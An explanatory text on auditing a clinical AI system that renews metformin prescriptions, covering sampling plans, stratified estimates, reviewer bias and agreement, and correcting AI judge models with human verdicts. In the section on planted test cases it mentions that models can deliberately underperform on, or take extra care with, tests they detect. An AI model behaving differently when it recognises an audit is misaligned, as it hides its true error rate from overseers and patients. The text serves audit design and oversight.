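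Those values come from manufacturing, where a buyer can return a bad batch of parts. The chapter suggests a consumer's risk below 10% if defective items are costly, and wrong prescriptions surely are. The clinic chain will argue for a higher pass mark, and patients usually won't be there to object. The health department should therefore choose both risks before the auditor draws the sample and publish them with the result.

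A pass also gives less information than an estimate. Under the 200-case plan, a system with a 3% error rate passes 44% of the time, so a clinic that passes could easily have an error rate between the acceptable and unacceptable levels. But *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys* notes that classifying a site as acceptable or unacceptable typically takes fewer cases than estimating its rate.

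An auditor can reduce the number of checks further by sampling in two stages. In an example from *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the inspector checks 88 items from a batch of 1,000, accepts the batch if there is at most 1 defect, and rejects it if there are 4 or more. With 2 or 3 defects, the inspector checks another 88 and accepts the batch if the two samples contain no more than 4 defects in total. The risks of accepting a bad batch or rejecting a good one are about the same as for a single sample of 134 with up to 3 defects allowed, but the inspector can usually stop after 88 if the batch is very good or very bad. This works because the plan sets the rules for both stages in advance, whereas an auditor who decides to sample again after seeing a disappointing result will pass too many bad systems.

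Supervisors from Malawi's health ministry visited HIV clinics every quarter and compared every patient's treatment card with the clinic's register, which took time away from helping the staff. Hedt-Gauthier, Tenthani and colleagues (2012), in *Improving data quality and supervision of antiretroviral therapy sites in Malawi*, tested acceptance sampling as a faster alternative at 19 clinics. They drew 76 cards at random from a clinic and called for a full check if 7 or more disagreed with the register. At three clinics with fewer than 76 patients, they relied on the full check. They chose the numbers so that a clinic with 95% agreement would have at most a 10% chance of failing and one with 85% agreement would have at most a 5% chance of passing.

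Supervisors also did the full check at every clinic so the researchers could test the shortcut. The shortcut correctly classified all 16 good clinics and the only one that was clearly bad. It would have cut the checking time from 28.5 hours to about 8. But the register had undercounted patients on one substitute drug regimen by 9.7%, and the undercount stayed the same because so few clinics failed and had their records corrected. With a stricter pass mark of fewer than 3 disagreements, the undercount fell to 3.1% and the time rose to about 13 hours.

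The results are encouraging, but a test with one bad clinic is weak evidence of how often the method would miss bad clinics. The researchers also took the next card whenever a selected one was missing. An auditor of AI recommendations shouldn't do this, because a clinic could hide a bad renewal by losing the file. The auditor should count a missing file as a failure or report it separately.

### Sampling some groups more heavily

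Suppose the next audit period contains 10,000 renewals, of which 200 (2%) are for patients whose latest eGFR was below 45. These are the renewals most likely to do harm, but a random sample of 400 will contain only about 8 of them. If all 8 are correct, the error rate in this group could still be as high as 31%.

The auditor can instead treat the two groups as separate strata and sample them at different rates. For example, the reviewers might check 100 of the 200 high-risk renewals and 300 of the other 9,800.

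| Stratum | All renewals | Checked | Wrong | Error rate | Estimated errors in the whole stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eGFR below 45 | 200 | 100 | 12 | 12% | 24 |
| All others | 9,800 | 300 | 3 | 1% | 98 |

There were 15 errors in 400 cases, or 3.75%, but that is not the system's error rate, since high-risk patients make up a quarter of the sample and only 2% of the list. To correct for this, the auditor weights each stratum by its share of the list:

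overall error rate = 0.02 × 12% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.22%

That is 122 errors in 10,000 renewals. The auditor should publish this overall rate alongside the 12%. Readers who saw only the overall rate would miss the problem among high-risk patients, and those who saw only the 12% would think the whole system was much worse than it is.

Oversampling high-risk patients reduces overall precision very little. The overall margin of error is about 1.11 percentage points, compared with 1.08 for a simple random sample of 400 from the same list, though both figures are rough because there are so few errors. The auditor also gets 100 high-risk cases to check instead of 8.

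Weighting changes estimates in real data too. Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues also used their samples to estimate the share of patients who had side effects. The simple average of the rates at 16 clinics is about 6.2%, but the researchers estimated 7.2% after weighting each clinic by its size. The weights are only as accurate as the counts used to calculate them, so this method depends on a complete list.

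The auditor should decide before sampling how many cases to check from each small group. If 3% of patients need an interpreter, a random sample of 400 renewals will include about 12 of theirs. Even if all 12 are correct, the error rate for that group could plausibly be as high as 22%. Estimating a 10% error rate to within 5 points takes about 139 cases from the group. If the group has only 60 renewals in the period, reviewers should check them all, and the auditor may still need to combine several periods to learn much about how the system treats these patients. The auditor should not divide one sample into 20 groups after the fact and report the worst, because even if the system treats everyone alike, about one group in 20 will look unusual by chance at the usual 5% level.

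### What complaints and appeals cannot show

Auditors can find errors with little effort by using complaints, because patients and doctors do the searching. But nobody can calculate an error rate from complaints, as the record of Medicare Advantage shows. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans within Medicare, the US health programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. They often require doctors to get permission before giving a treatment.

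KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that patients or doctors appealed 11.5% of the plans' refusals that year, and that 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. That success rate can't be used as the error rate for all refusals, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and some win because they send documents that the insurer had not seen. If every successful appeal shows a wrong refusal, then about 9% of all refusals are known to have been wrong. Nobody appealed another 88.5%, so the true figure could be anywhere from 9% to 98%.

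In *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) reviewed a stratified random sample of 250 denied requests for prior authorization and 250 denied payments, all from one week in June 2019 at 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers. The review covered insurers' decisions in general, not AI in particular. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OIG dings Medicare Advantage plans for use of prior authorization*, 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, and 18% of the denied payments met the coverage and billing rules.

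A few hundred randomly chosen files therefore gave a usable estimate, which hundreds of thousands of appeals could not. The comparison is inexact because the years differ. But according to the legal news site JD Supra, the inspector general had also reported in 2018 that insurers reversed about 75% of appealed refusals, so the gap between the two kinds of figure is not new.

The sample also had weaknesses. After the inspector general excluded ineligible cases, 247 refused requests and 183 refused payments remained, according to Mondaq's *HHS OIG Report on Prior Authorizations Under Medicare Advantage*. If the 247 were a simple random sample, the 13% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. More than a quarter of the payment cases dropped out, which widens the margin.

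Trends in appeals are also hard to interpret. According to LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of services for older people, KFF analyzed newly published 2025 data from 14 companies and found that 67% of Medicare Advantage appeals succeeded. Insurers may have become more careful, more people with weak cases may have appealed, or the two sets of data may cover different plans. Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that official guidance advises against using such reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

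Complaints also tend to be about refusals rather than wrongful approvals. A patient who can't get metformin will call the clinic, but a patient who gets it despite failing kidneys may not find out about the mistake for months. An auditor who relied on complaints would conclude that the system was too cautious, even if its worst errors were dangerous renewals.

The auditor should still read the complaints and any cases that staff or software have flagged. These complaints and cases may reveal a kind of error that the criteria don't cover, or a group of patients that should have its own stratum. The auditor should report errors found this way separately and leave them out of the error rate, unless the case is also in the random sample.

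### When one fault causes many errors

An AI system that misreads a certain kind of lab report may misread all of them, whereas two hundred doctors who each make one mistake will probably make different ones. Suppose the reviewers find 12 errors in 400 renewals, and 9 come from a single clinic whose lab reports put the day before the month. The error rate is 3%, but fixing the date format would bring it down to about 0.75%. The auditor should therefore report the number of separate causes as well as the number of errors.

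When errors cluster this way, a random sample can still estimate the error rate for the period it came from. If 3% of the renewals on the list are wrong, the sample will reflect that whether the errors have one cause or a hundred. But clustering makes the estimate a poor guide to the next period, because the clinic may fix its date format or ten more clinics may adopt the faulty one.

The formulas do go wrong if the auditor saves effort by choosing a few clinics and reading many files at each. Suppose the auditor picks 10 clinics at random and checks 40 renewals at each. If errors depend partly on the clinic, the fortieth file from one place adds less information than the first file from somewhere new. A rough correction divides the sample size by

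1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of cases per clinic and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike the cases within a clinic are. With m = 40 and ρ = 0.05, the divisor is 2.95, so the 400 cases are worth about 136. At an error rate of 10%, the margin grows from about 3 points to 5. When the records are electronic there is seldom a good reason to accept this, because the auditor can draw files from every clinic at almost no extra cost.

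The zero-error bound is especially vulnerable to dependence between cases. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* warns that documents with the same author, or prompts with a common origin, may not be independent. In a clinic, the same patient's renewals in January, April and July present a similar problem. If the auditor drew 1,000 patients, checked three renewals for each and found no errors, the 3,000 cases could provide little more evidence than 1,000 independent ones. The upper bound on the error rate would then be closer to 0.3% than to 0.1%.

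### Real cases and planted ones

An auditor could avoid much of this trouble by writing test cases, submitting them to the system and counting the wrong answers. But the operator might recognise the tests and take more care with them. If the clinic can identify the auditor's account, it can send the auditor's requests to a newer model or have a doctor look at them first. In the Volkswagen scandal, the cars' software reduced emissions when it detected a laboratory test.

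The model may also behave differently if it detects an audit. Kaur notes from earlier research that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect. A model that recognises a test could presumably also be more careful during it, which would make the clinic's error rate look lower than it is.

Unlike invented test cases, renewals drawn from the log can't have been given special treatment by the clinic or the model, because when the system recommended a renewal in July, nobody knew whether the auditor would pick it in October. The clinic does know that an audit will come and may take more care with every renewal, which benefits patients. Real cases also arise in their true proportions, whereas a set of test cases reflects its author's guesses about what patients ask for, so a 4% failure rate on invented requests is not an estimate of the failure rate on real ones.

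Planted cases are still useful for situations that the log doesn't contain. For example, if no patient in the period asked for a renewal the day before a scan with iodine-based dye, the auditor can invent one who does, with an eGFR of 45, and see whether the system passes the request to a doctor. The auditor can also submit two requests that are identical except for one fact, such as the patient's sex or the language of the message. If the system treats them differently several times in a row, that fact is very probably the reason. This is hard to establish from real patients, who differ in many ways.

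To make such tests hard to recognise, the auditor should send them through the ordinary patient website, a few at a time, with the spelling mistakes and irrelevant details that real requests contain. One person at the clinic has to know about the tests, so that no pharmacy fills a prescription for somebody who doesn't exist. The auditor should report the results of these tests separately from the error rate. A wrong answer proves that the system can make that mistake, but ten right answers are much weaker evidence that it won't, since a system that gets such cases wrong a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of getting all ten right.

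## Judging the sampled recommendations

After the auditor samples 400 metformin renewals, reviewers have to decide which were wrong. They miss some errors and object to some sound renewals, and when errors are rare, the mistaken objections can outnumber the real errors. A good procedure limits both kinds of mistake and measures how many remain.

### Preparing the reviewers

Reviewers need enough expertise for the criteria they apply. A trained clerk can check whether a file contains an eGFR from the past year, but judging whether a doctor weighed metformin's risks sensibly requires someone who prescribes it.

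Before the real review, each reviewer should judge perhaps 40 practice renewals on which a few senior clinicians have already agreed. Suppose one reviewer passes six renewals that the clinicians failed, and in all six the last kidney test was 13 months old. She has probably read "once a year" as "once in each calendar year", and the auditor can correct her before she repeats the mistake on real files. If most reviewers get the same six wrong, the criterion is unclear and the auditor needs to rewrite it.

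The auditor can also slip files with known answers into the real review to measure how many errors the reviewers catch and how many sound renewals they wrongly flag, including at the end of a long day.

### Hiding what happened to the patient

People who know how a case ended tend to judge the decision by its result (*outcome bias*) and to think they would have predicted it (*hindsight bias*). Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, tested for both biases in 191 Dutch doctors, most of them emergency physicians. The doctors read descriptions of four emergency cases and said whether the care was adequate. They were told at random that the patient did well, that the patient did badly, or nothing about the outcome. The table shows the share who called the care adequate in three of the cases.

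| Case, with the quality of care the researchers intended | Patient did badly | Outcome hidden | Patient did well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Injury (below average) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the fourth case, where a patient with a headache received excellent care, the outcome made no difference. Doctors who learned that the patient with abdominal pain did badly put the chance of a bad outcome at 32%, compared with 15% among doctors who weren't told the outcome. Knowing the outcome influenced more experienced doctors just as much.

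Older and newer experiments both found that reviewers rate the same care lower when the patient does worse. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave 112 anaesthesiologists cases that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The reviewers were about 30% more likely to call the care substandard when the injury was permanent. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors gave the same decisions an average of 5.25 out of 10 when the patient did badly and 6.26 when the patient did well. A score of 5 or less meant insufficient performance.

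The chest-pain case shows why the auditor should hide good outcomes as well as bad ones. Three times as many doctors accepted poor care when they knew the patient had recovered as when they didn't know the outcome. A reviewer who sees that a patient was fine in September may likewise excuse a July renewal that nobody should have made.

The file for a July renewal should therefore end in July. Reviewers also shouldn't know which files came from complaints. These experiments asked for overall judgements, so the bias is probably weaker for a factual criterion such as whether the file contains a recent blood test.

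### Hiding the AI's recommendation

Reviewers who can see that the AI system recommended renewal may look less hard for reasons against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of this effect in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers critically. Each diagnosed six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

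Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. Half of the first group's recommendations were also sound, so reading a wrong one probably had a larger effect than these averages suggest.

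Wrong AI advice can be convincing when physicians think a cited source supports it. In a study of skin disease, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer and the sources it cited. In 48 instances, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians abandoned their correct answer in 15 of the 23 instances where they thought at least one source supported the AI's answer, and in 2 of the 25 where they thought none did.

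This comparison was not randomised, and a physician whom the AI had already persuaded may have judged its sources more kindly. The comparison is still a good reason to hide the system's explanations and citations as well as its recommendation. In an audit, those 17 reversals would be errors that a reviewer caught and then let through.

Expertise helps people reject wrong AI recommendations, but not enough to rely on it. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists saw a wrong AI prediction in 120 of 5,264 readings and did harm by adopting it in only 12. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that, in a simulation with 20 radiology residents, those with more training were much harder to mislead.

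*Augmentation or erosion* describes an older experiment with a less reassuring result, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. An audit reviewer who has just read 50 sound renewals in a row has much the same reason to trust the next one.

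The effect also seems to occur in ordinary care. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), trained physicians examined 1,469 records from Kenyan clinics that used an AI adviser. They judged that 115 of the adviser's responses contained harmful recommendations, and that clinicians had fully or partly adopted 67 of them.

Seeing the AI's answer can improve reviewers' accuracy overall, but it makes them worse at judging the recommendations that were wrong, which are the ones an auditor wants to find. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% once they saw the AI's answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial from the same year in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. These results are a good argument for using AI in a clinic, but not for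 showing its answers to reviewers in an audit.

The auditor can get most of the benefit by showing the system's recommendation only after the reviewer has locked in an answer. The reviewer first reads the July record and decides whether to renew the drug or pass the request to a doctor. If the reviewer notices an overlooked test result after seeing the recommendation and wants to change the answer, the auditor keeps both answers and sends the case to adjudication.

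This works less well when the output is a page of advice to a patient, because reviewers have to read the advice to judge it. They can still write down what a correct answer must contain before they read it.

### Two reviewers and an adjudicator

Two people should judge each file without seeing each other's verdicts. The Mayo Clinic used this method to check an AI assistant that answers patients' questions before and after surgery. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) report in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* that two physicians from a pool of three judged each of 1,285 exchanges with real patients. They discussed their disagreements, and the third physician joined in when necessary.

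Discussing a disagreement is quick, and often one reviewer has just missed a page. But a junior doctor may give way to a senior one who is wrong. It is safer for a third reviewer to read the file and both reviewers' reasons, without names, and decide before anyone talks.

Each reviewer has to write down the fact that determined their judgment, such as "eGFR 28 on March 3, no doctor's note since", so that the adjudicator can see whether the two disagree about a fact or about what the criterion means. If they disagree about the meaning, the auditor should clarify the criterion and apply it again to every file it affects, including those on which the reviewers agreed, because both may have misread it.

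### Measuring agreement with kappa

If two reviewers agree on 91% of renewals, they may sound reliable. But suppose each approves 90% of them. Even if they decided at random, both would approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the files and both would reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. Kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers actually fill:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

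In a sample of 400 renewals, these two reviewers each flag 40 as wrong, and they agree on 364. Both flag the same 22, and each flags 18 that the other passes, so they agree on fewer than half of the 58 renewals that at least one of them flags.

Kappa becomes unstable when failures are rare. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, two raters gave the same clinical scores to 98.2% of 110 chatbot answers, yet a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was only 0.49. Its 95% range ran from about zero to 1 because nearly all the answers had the same score, so the result depended on a couple of cases. In *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery*, the raters put every answer in the same category for one criterion. That made chance agreement 100%, so kappa can't be calculated because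 its formula divides zero by zero.

An auditor should also publish the counts behind kappa: how many files both reviewers failed, how many both passed, and how many they disagreed on.

### How well clinicians agree

Clinicians agree fairly well about whether care harmed a patient, but much less about whether the harm was preventable. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* reports that when different doctors reviewed the same 19 hospital records, kappa was 0.66 for harm and 0.03 for preventability. The sample is small, but other studies also found only moderate agreement on preventability. *Prevalence and consequences of patient safety incidents in general practice* reports a kappa of 0.58 for preventable harm in Dutch family doctors' records.

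The auditor's choice of reviewers can matter a great deal. In *Development of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Avoidability Assessment Tool*, six reviewers judged 50 reports of drug reactions, and kappa for pairs of reviewers ranged from 0.12 to 0.75. A better form doesn't necessarily improve agreement. *Methods for evaluating adverse drug event preventability in emergency department patients* compared three written methods on 1,356 cases, and agreement between clinicians was 0.53 to 0.55 with all of them.

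Results for AI outputs vary even more. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, five raters had a kappa of 0.85 on whether chatbot answers about diabetic kidney disease were safe. For accuracy, the reliability of a single rater's score, measured on a similar scale, was 0.65, while the reliability of the five raters' average was 0.90. In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, experts approved of most AI advice about emergency visits, but their agreement on individual answers was close to zero. A high average score can therefore hide disagreement among reviewers about which answers are good.

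Agreement between reviewers usually looks much better after a second round of rating. At a Canadian hospital, three pairs of reviewers judged problems that patients reported after going home. According to *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, the pairs' kappas rose from 0.30, 0.33 and 0.14 to 0.62, 0.76 and 0.67 after they rated cases again.

If reviewers return only to the cases they disagreed on, agreement can't fall, because each disagreement either remains or is resolved. They also never reopen a case on which both made the same mistake. If the two reviewers who split on 36 of 400 renewals talk and settle 30 of them, half as passes and half as failures, agreement rises from 91% to 98.5% and kappa from 0.5 to 0.92. Neither reviewer would necessarily judge the next 400 files better.

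The verdicts settled through discussion may well be more accurate, so the auditor can use them for the error rate. But the auditor should calculate the reported kappa from the verdicts given before the discussion.

### Correcting for reviewer error

Suppose that 4% of renewals are truly wrong, and that reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones but also flag 5% of the sound ones. They will report

0.04 × 80% + 0.96 × 5% = 3.2% + 4.8% = 8%

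The reported rate is double the true one, and most of the renewals the reviewers flagged were fine. Even a small rate of false flags has a large effect here because there are 24 sound renewals for every wrong one. With these reviewers, the reported rate is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when it is above 20%.

Adjudication helps more than one might expect. Suppose two such reviewers judge every file and a third, equally fallible, decides when they disagree. If the three make mistakes independently, together they catch 90% of the wrong renewals and flag only 0.7% of the sound ones, so the reported rate is about 4.3%. The third reviewer reads only about 42 of the 400 files. The gain shrinks if all three tend to misread the same confusing lab report.

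The auditor can also correct the result with arithmetic:

true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate) = (8% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 4%

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen and applies it to AI graders. The formula works the same way for human reviewers.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. A reported 8% in a sample of 400 has a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points. Dividing by 75% widens this to 3.5 points, so the corrected estimate is 4%, but the true error rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 7.5%. This range assumes that the auditor knows the catch rate and the false-flag rate exactly. If the false-flag rate is 3% the corrected error rate is 6.5%, and if it is 7% the corrected error rate is 1.4%. An auditor who estimates the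 false-flag rate from 100 sound files can't tell these possibilities apart.

If reviewers flag a smaller share of recommendations than their estimated false-flag rate, the formula gives a negative error rate. Its accuracy also depends on the files used to test the reviewers. Planted errors are often more obvious than real ones, which makes the catch rate look too high and the corrected error rate too low. It is therefore better to reduce reviewers' mistakes first, then use the formula to correct for those that remain.

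### How judge models grade

A judge model can review 20,000 renewals, which is too many for two clinicians who each spend 20 minutes on a file, and it costs much less per file. The auditor gives the model the criteria, the patient's record and the recommendation, and asks for a verdict with reasons.

The Mayo Clinic's judge, for example, received the patient's question, the assistant's answer, the type of surgery and relevant passages from approved guidance. Its instructions had it determine, in order, whether the assistant was supposed to handle this kind of question, whether the assistant had answered well or properly declined to answer, and which of four labels applied as a result. The developers refined the instructions on 132 simulated questions, then froze them before applying the judge to the 1,285 real exchanges.

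The judge chose the same label as the physicians in 93.1% of cases, with a kappa of 0.85. It caught 322 of the 357 answers the physicians considered wrong and flagged 50 of the 928 they considered right. It estimated the assistant's error rate at 28.9%, close to the physicians' estimate of 27.8%.

The two error rates are close partly because the judge's 35 misses and 50 false flags nearly cancel out. If only 4% of the assistant's answers were wrong, they would not cancel, and a judge with the same rates of misses and false flags would report an error rate of 8.8%. A judge that estimates the error rate well for a system with many errors may therefore overstate it for a system with few.

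Judges also have biases. Collaco and colleagues list preferences for long or polished answers and for answers from the same or related models, sensitivity to how the instructions are worded, and difficulty noticing subtle clinical mistakes. The choice of judge also matters. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* compared five OpenAI models with two doctors in rating the disclaimers and referrals in AI answers to patients. The doctors' agreement with each other ranged from 0.58 to 0.76, depending on which system wrote the answers, while the judges' agreement with the doctors ranged from 0.33 to 0.71.

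### Correcting a judge with human verdicts

An auditor who wants to use a judge can have people check a random part of the same list. Suppose the judge flags 6.0% of 20,000 renewals. Reviewers then examine a random 500 of them. On these 500 the judge flags 6.4% (32 renewals) and the reviewers flag 4.4% (22), so the judge flags 2 percentage points too many. The auditor subtracts this from the result for the whole list:

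estimate = 6.0% − (6.4% − 4.4%) = 4.0%

This is a simple case of *prediction-powered inference*, a family of methods that use a small set of human labels to correct a large set of automatic ones. It doesn't require separate estimates of the judge's catch rate and false-flag rate.

The judge improves precision only if it flags mostly the same renewals as the reviewers. The margin of error is roughly

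margin = 1.96 × √((s − d²) / n)

where s is the share of the checked renewals on which the judge and the reviewers differ, d is the gap between their two rates (here 0.02) and n is 500. The reviewers' verdicts alone would give an estimate of 4.4% with a margin of 1.80 points. The table shows the margin with the judge for three degrees of overlap.

| Both flag | Only the judge flags | Only the reviewers flag | Margin of error with the judge |
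|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 11 | 1 | 1.35 points |
| 18 | 14 | 4 | 1.65 points |
| 14 | 18 | 8 | 1.99 points |

In the last row, the auditor would have done better to ignore the judge, even though it agreed with the reviewers on about 95% of the files. Newer versions of the method give a weak judge less weight, but estimating that weight from a few labels adds uncertainty.

Real AI judges often fail this kind of test. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight AI models grade one another's answers to exam questions, which made 56 combinations of judge and graded model. With the Rogan–Gladen type of correction, calibrating the judge took fewer human labels than checking a random sample by hand in only 6 of the 56 combinations on one exam, and in none on another, which included images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of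 the time, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 was right on about 81% of the questions, so a judge that approved every answer would have scored nearly as well.

Those calculations favour the judge because they leave out the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to calibrate it on. But exam questions are hard to grade without knowing the answer, whereas a judge of metformin renewals can check the drug label and the patient's blood test.

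The judge may be more useful if the auditor uses it only to divide the list into groups. Suppose the middle row of the table describes the judge, and the reviewers check 100 of the 1,200 renewals it flagged and 400 of the 18,800 it passed. If the auditor weights each group's results by the group's size, the margin of error is about 1 point, with the same 500 human verdicts. Choi and colleagues tested a similar approach that grouped answers by the model's stated confidence. Most of the models were badly overconfident, but the estimates were still sound because the method requires only random sampling within each group and correct weights.

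Reviewers must not know which renewals the judge flagged. If they see its verdicts, they may defer to them, as doctors defer to wrong diagnostic advice. The judge and the reviewers would then seem to agree, the correction would shrink towards zero, and the auditor would publish something close to the judge's uncorrected 6%. Reviewers must also check renewals the judge didn't flag, because checking only the flagged ones reveals false alarms but none of the errors the judge missed.

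Auditors should also collect new human verdicts in each audit period. If the true error rate rose to 10% in the next period, the judge in the middle row would flag about 10.8% of cases, and subtracting the old 2 points would give 8.8%. Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen formula avoids this mistake, as long as the judge still catches the same share of errors and wrongly flags the same share of sound cases. A new kind of error that the judge can't recognise would make both corrected rates wrong. Both methods also treat the reviewers' final verdicts as the truth, so any mistakes that remain after adjudication carry over into the corrected rate.

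### When the judge shares the system's errors

The Mayo Clinic's judge and the assistant it graded both ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge had an additional knowledge base, and the physicians' verdicts show that it caught most of the assistant's errors. But the study didn't test whether a different model would have caught more.

In the metformin audit, suppose the renewal system reads "04/05" on a lab report as April 5 when the lab meant May 4, and so treats the wrong test as the latest. A judge built on the same model may read the date the same way and find nothing wrong. Running that judge three times, or adding two more from the same developer, could produce unanimous approval but little new evidence.

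If this fault affects 1.5% of renewals, the random 500 will include about seven or eight of them, and the reviewers will probably notice. If it affects 0.1%, or 20 of the 20,000, there is a 61% chance that the 500 include none. In that case, the judge would miss these errors on the whole list and the reviewers would see no sign of them. An auditor looking for rare severe errors should also use methods that don't depend on a language model, such as a simple program that compares dates and test values in the original lab data.

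Using another developer's model as the judge is a sensible precaution, though the evidence for it is indirect. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating averaged from three models of different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% range of 1.4 to 13.9. However, the researchers had inserted the errors, so the other models had no particular reason to share them. An auditor needs to catch mistakes that models make on their own, and different developers' models may have learned some of the same ones.

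## Setting the review cycle and acting on findings

Even a carefully judged sample of metformin renewals describes only the months it came from. How soon the auditor should repeat the audit depends on how many recommendations the system makes, how much harm a wrong one can do, how often the system or its surroundings change, and how long a fault could go unnoticed.

### Choosing the interval

Suppose the clinic chain's system renews 1,600 metformin prescriptions a month, and an update raises its error rate from 2% to 4%, so the chain sends out 32 more wrong renewals a month. By NIST's formula, an auditor must review about 580 cases to keep the chance of missing this rise to 10%. Assume that the fault begins on the first day of an audit period, and that reviewing the sample and fixing the fault take a month after the period ends. The table shows the result if each case takes 20 minutes to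 review at $100 an hour.

| Review | How long the fault runs | Extra wrong renewals | Cases reviewed per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 2 months | 64 | 6,960 | $232,000 |
| Quarterly | 4 months | 128 | 2,320 | $77,000 |
| Yearly | 13 months | 416 | 580 | $19,000 |

These figures assume that the auditor finds the fault at the first opportunity, which is optimistic for yearly audits. A fault that starts in October raises the calendar-year error rate from 2% to only 2.5%. The auditor will probably miss this increase in a sample of 580, so the fault may run for 16 months and produce 512 extra wrong renewals. The auditor can reduce this risk by drawing more of the sample from the latest weeks and weighting the results.

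To choose an interval, the auditor turns the calculation around:

longest interval = tolerable extra errors / (monthly volume × rise in error rate) − time to act

If the health department will tolerate 100 extra minor errors from one fault, the interval is 100/32 − 1, or about two months. Now suppose a fault makes an extra 0.5% of renewals severely wrong, or 8 a month, and the department will tolerate no more than 3. The formula gives a negative interval because the errors would exceed the limit during the month it takes to act, however often the audits run. The chain needs a check that runs before each renewal goes out, such as a program that blocks renewals for any patient with an eGFR below 30.

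How often such faults arise depends on how often the vendor changes the system. If a new fault appears every year, quarterly audits prevent up to 288 more wrong renewals a year than yearly audits do and cost about $58,000 more, or roughly $200 for each error avoided. If the vendor seldom changes anything and a fault appears once in five years, each error avoided costs about $1,000.

Patients complain about wrongful refusals, so some faults come to light without an audit. But they seldom complain about wrongful renewals, so the interval between audits should suit the errors that only an audit would find.

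### Events that start a review early

The contract should also name the triggers for an early review. For the metformin system, these should include:

- a new model version or a change to the prompt
- a new group of patients, for example because the chain has bought clinics where most patients are over 75
- a change to the drug label or to the clinical guideline
- a serious incident, such as a patient who develops lactic acidosis after a renewal

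*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance for British hospitals from the Royal College of Radiologists, describes two software updates that changed the results of AI tools. At one site, staff upgraded the software on their mammography equipment. The AI tool that read the images then flagged nearly half of the examinations for recall, three times as many as before, although nobody had changed the AI. In the other case, the vendor updated a tool that measures lung nodules, and an internal audit compared the two versions on the same scans. The versions found different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases, and their size measurements differed enough to alter the follow-up in about 20% of patients.

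The clinic chain can make the same comparison with stored requests. Suppose it runs 2,000 of last month's requests through the old and new versions, and the recommendations differ for 60. Reviewers who don't know which version gave which answer can read those 60 in about 20 hours and judge whether the update did more good than harm. They won't find errors that both versions make, so the comparison doesn't replace the periodic audit.

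An AI tool can cause harm when it is used on a new group of patients, even if the software stays the same. In a hypothetical case from the Royal College of Radiologists, a hospital uses AI to move urgent head scans to the top of the radiologist's list, but the tool is not approved for children. A child with a brain bleed waits several hours for a report. The radiographer who took the scan had noticed the abnormality but assumed the tool would flag it.

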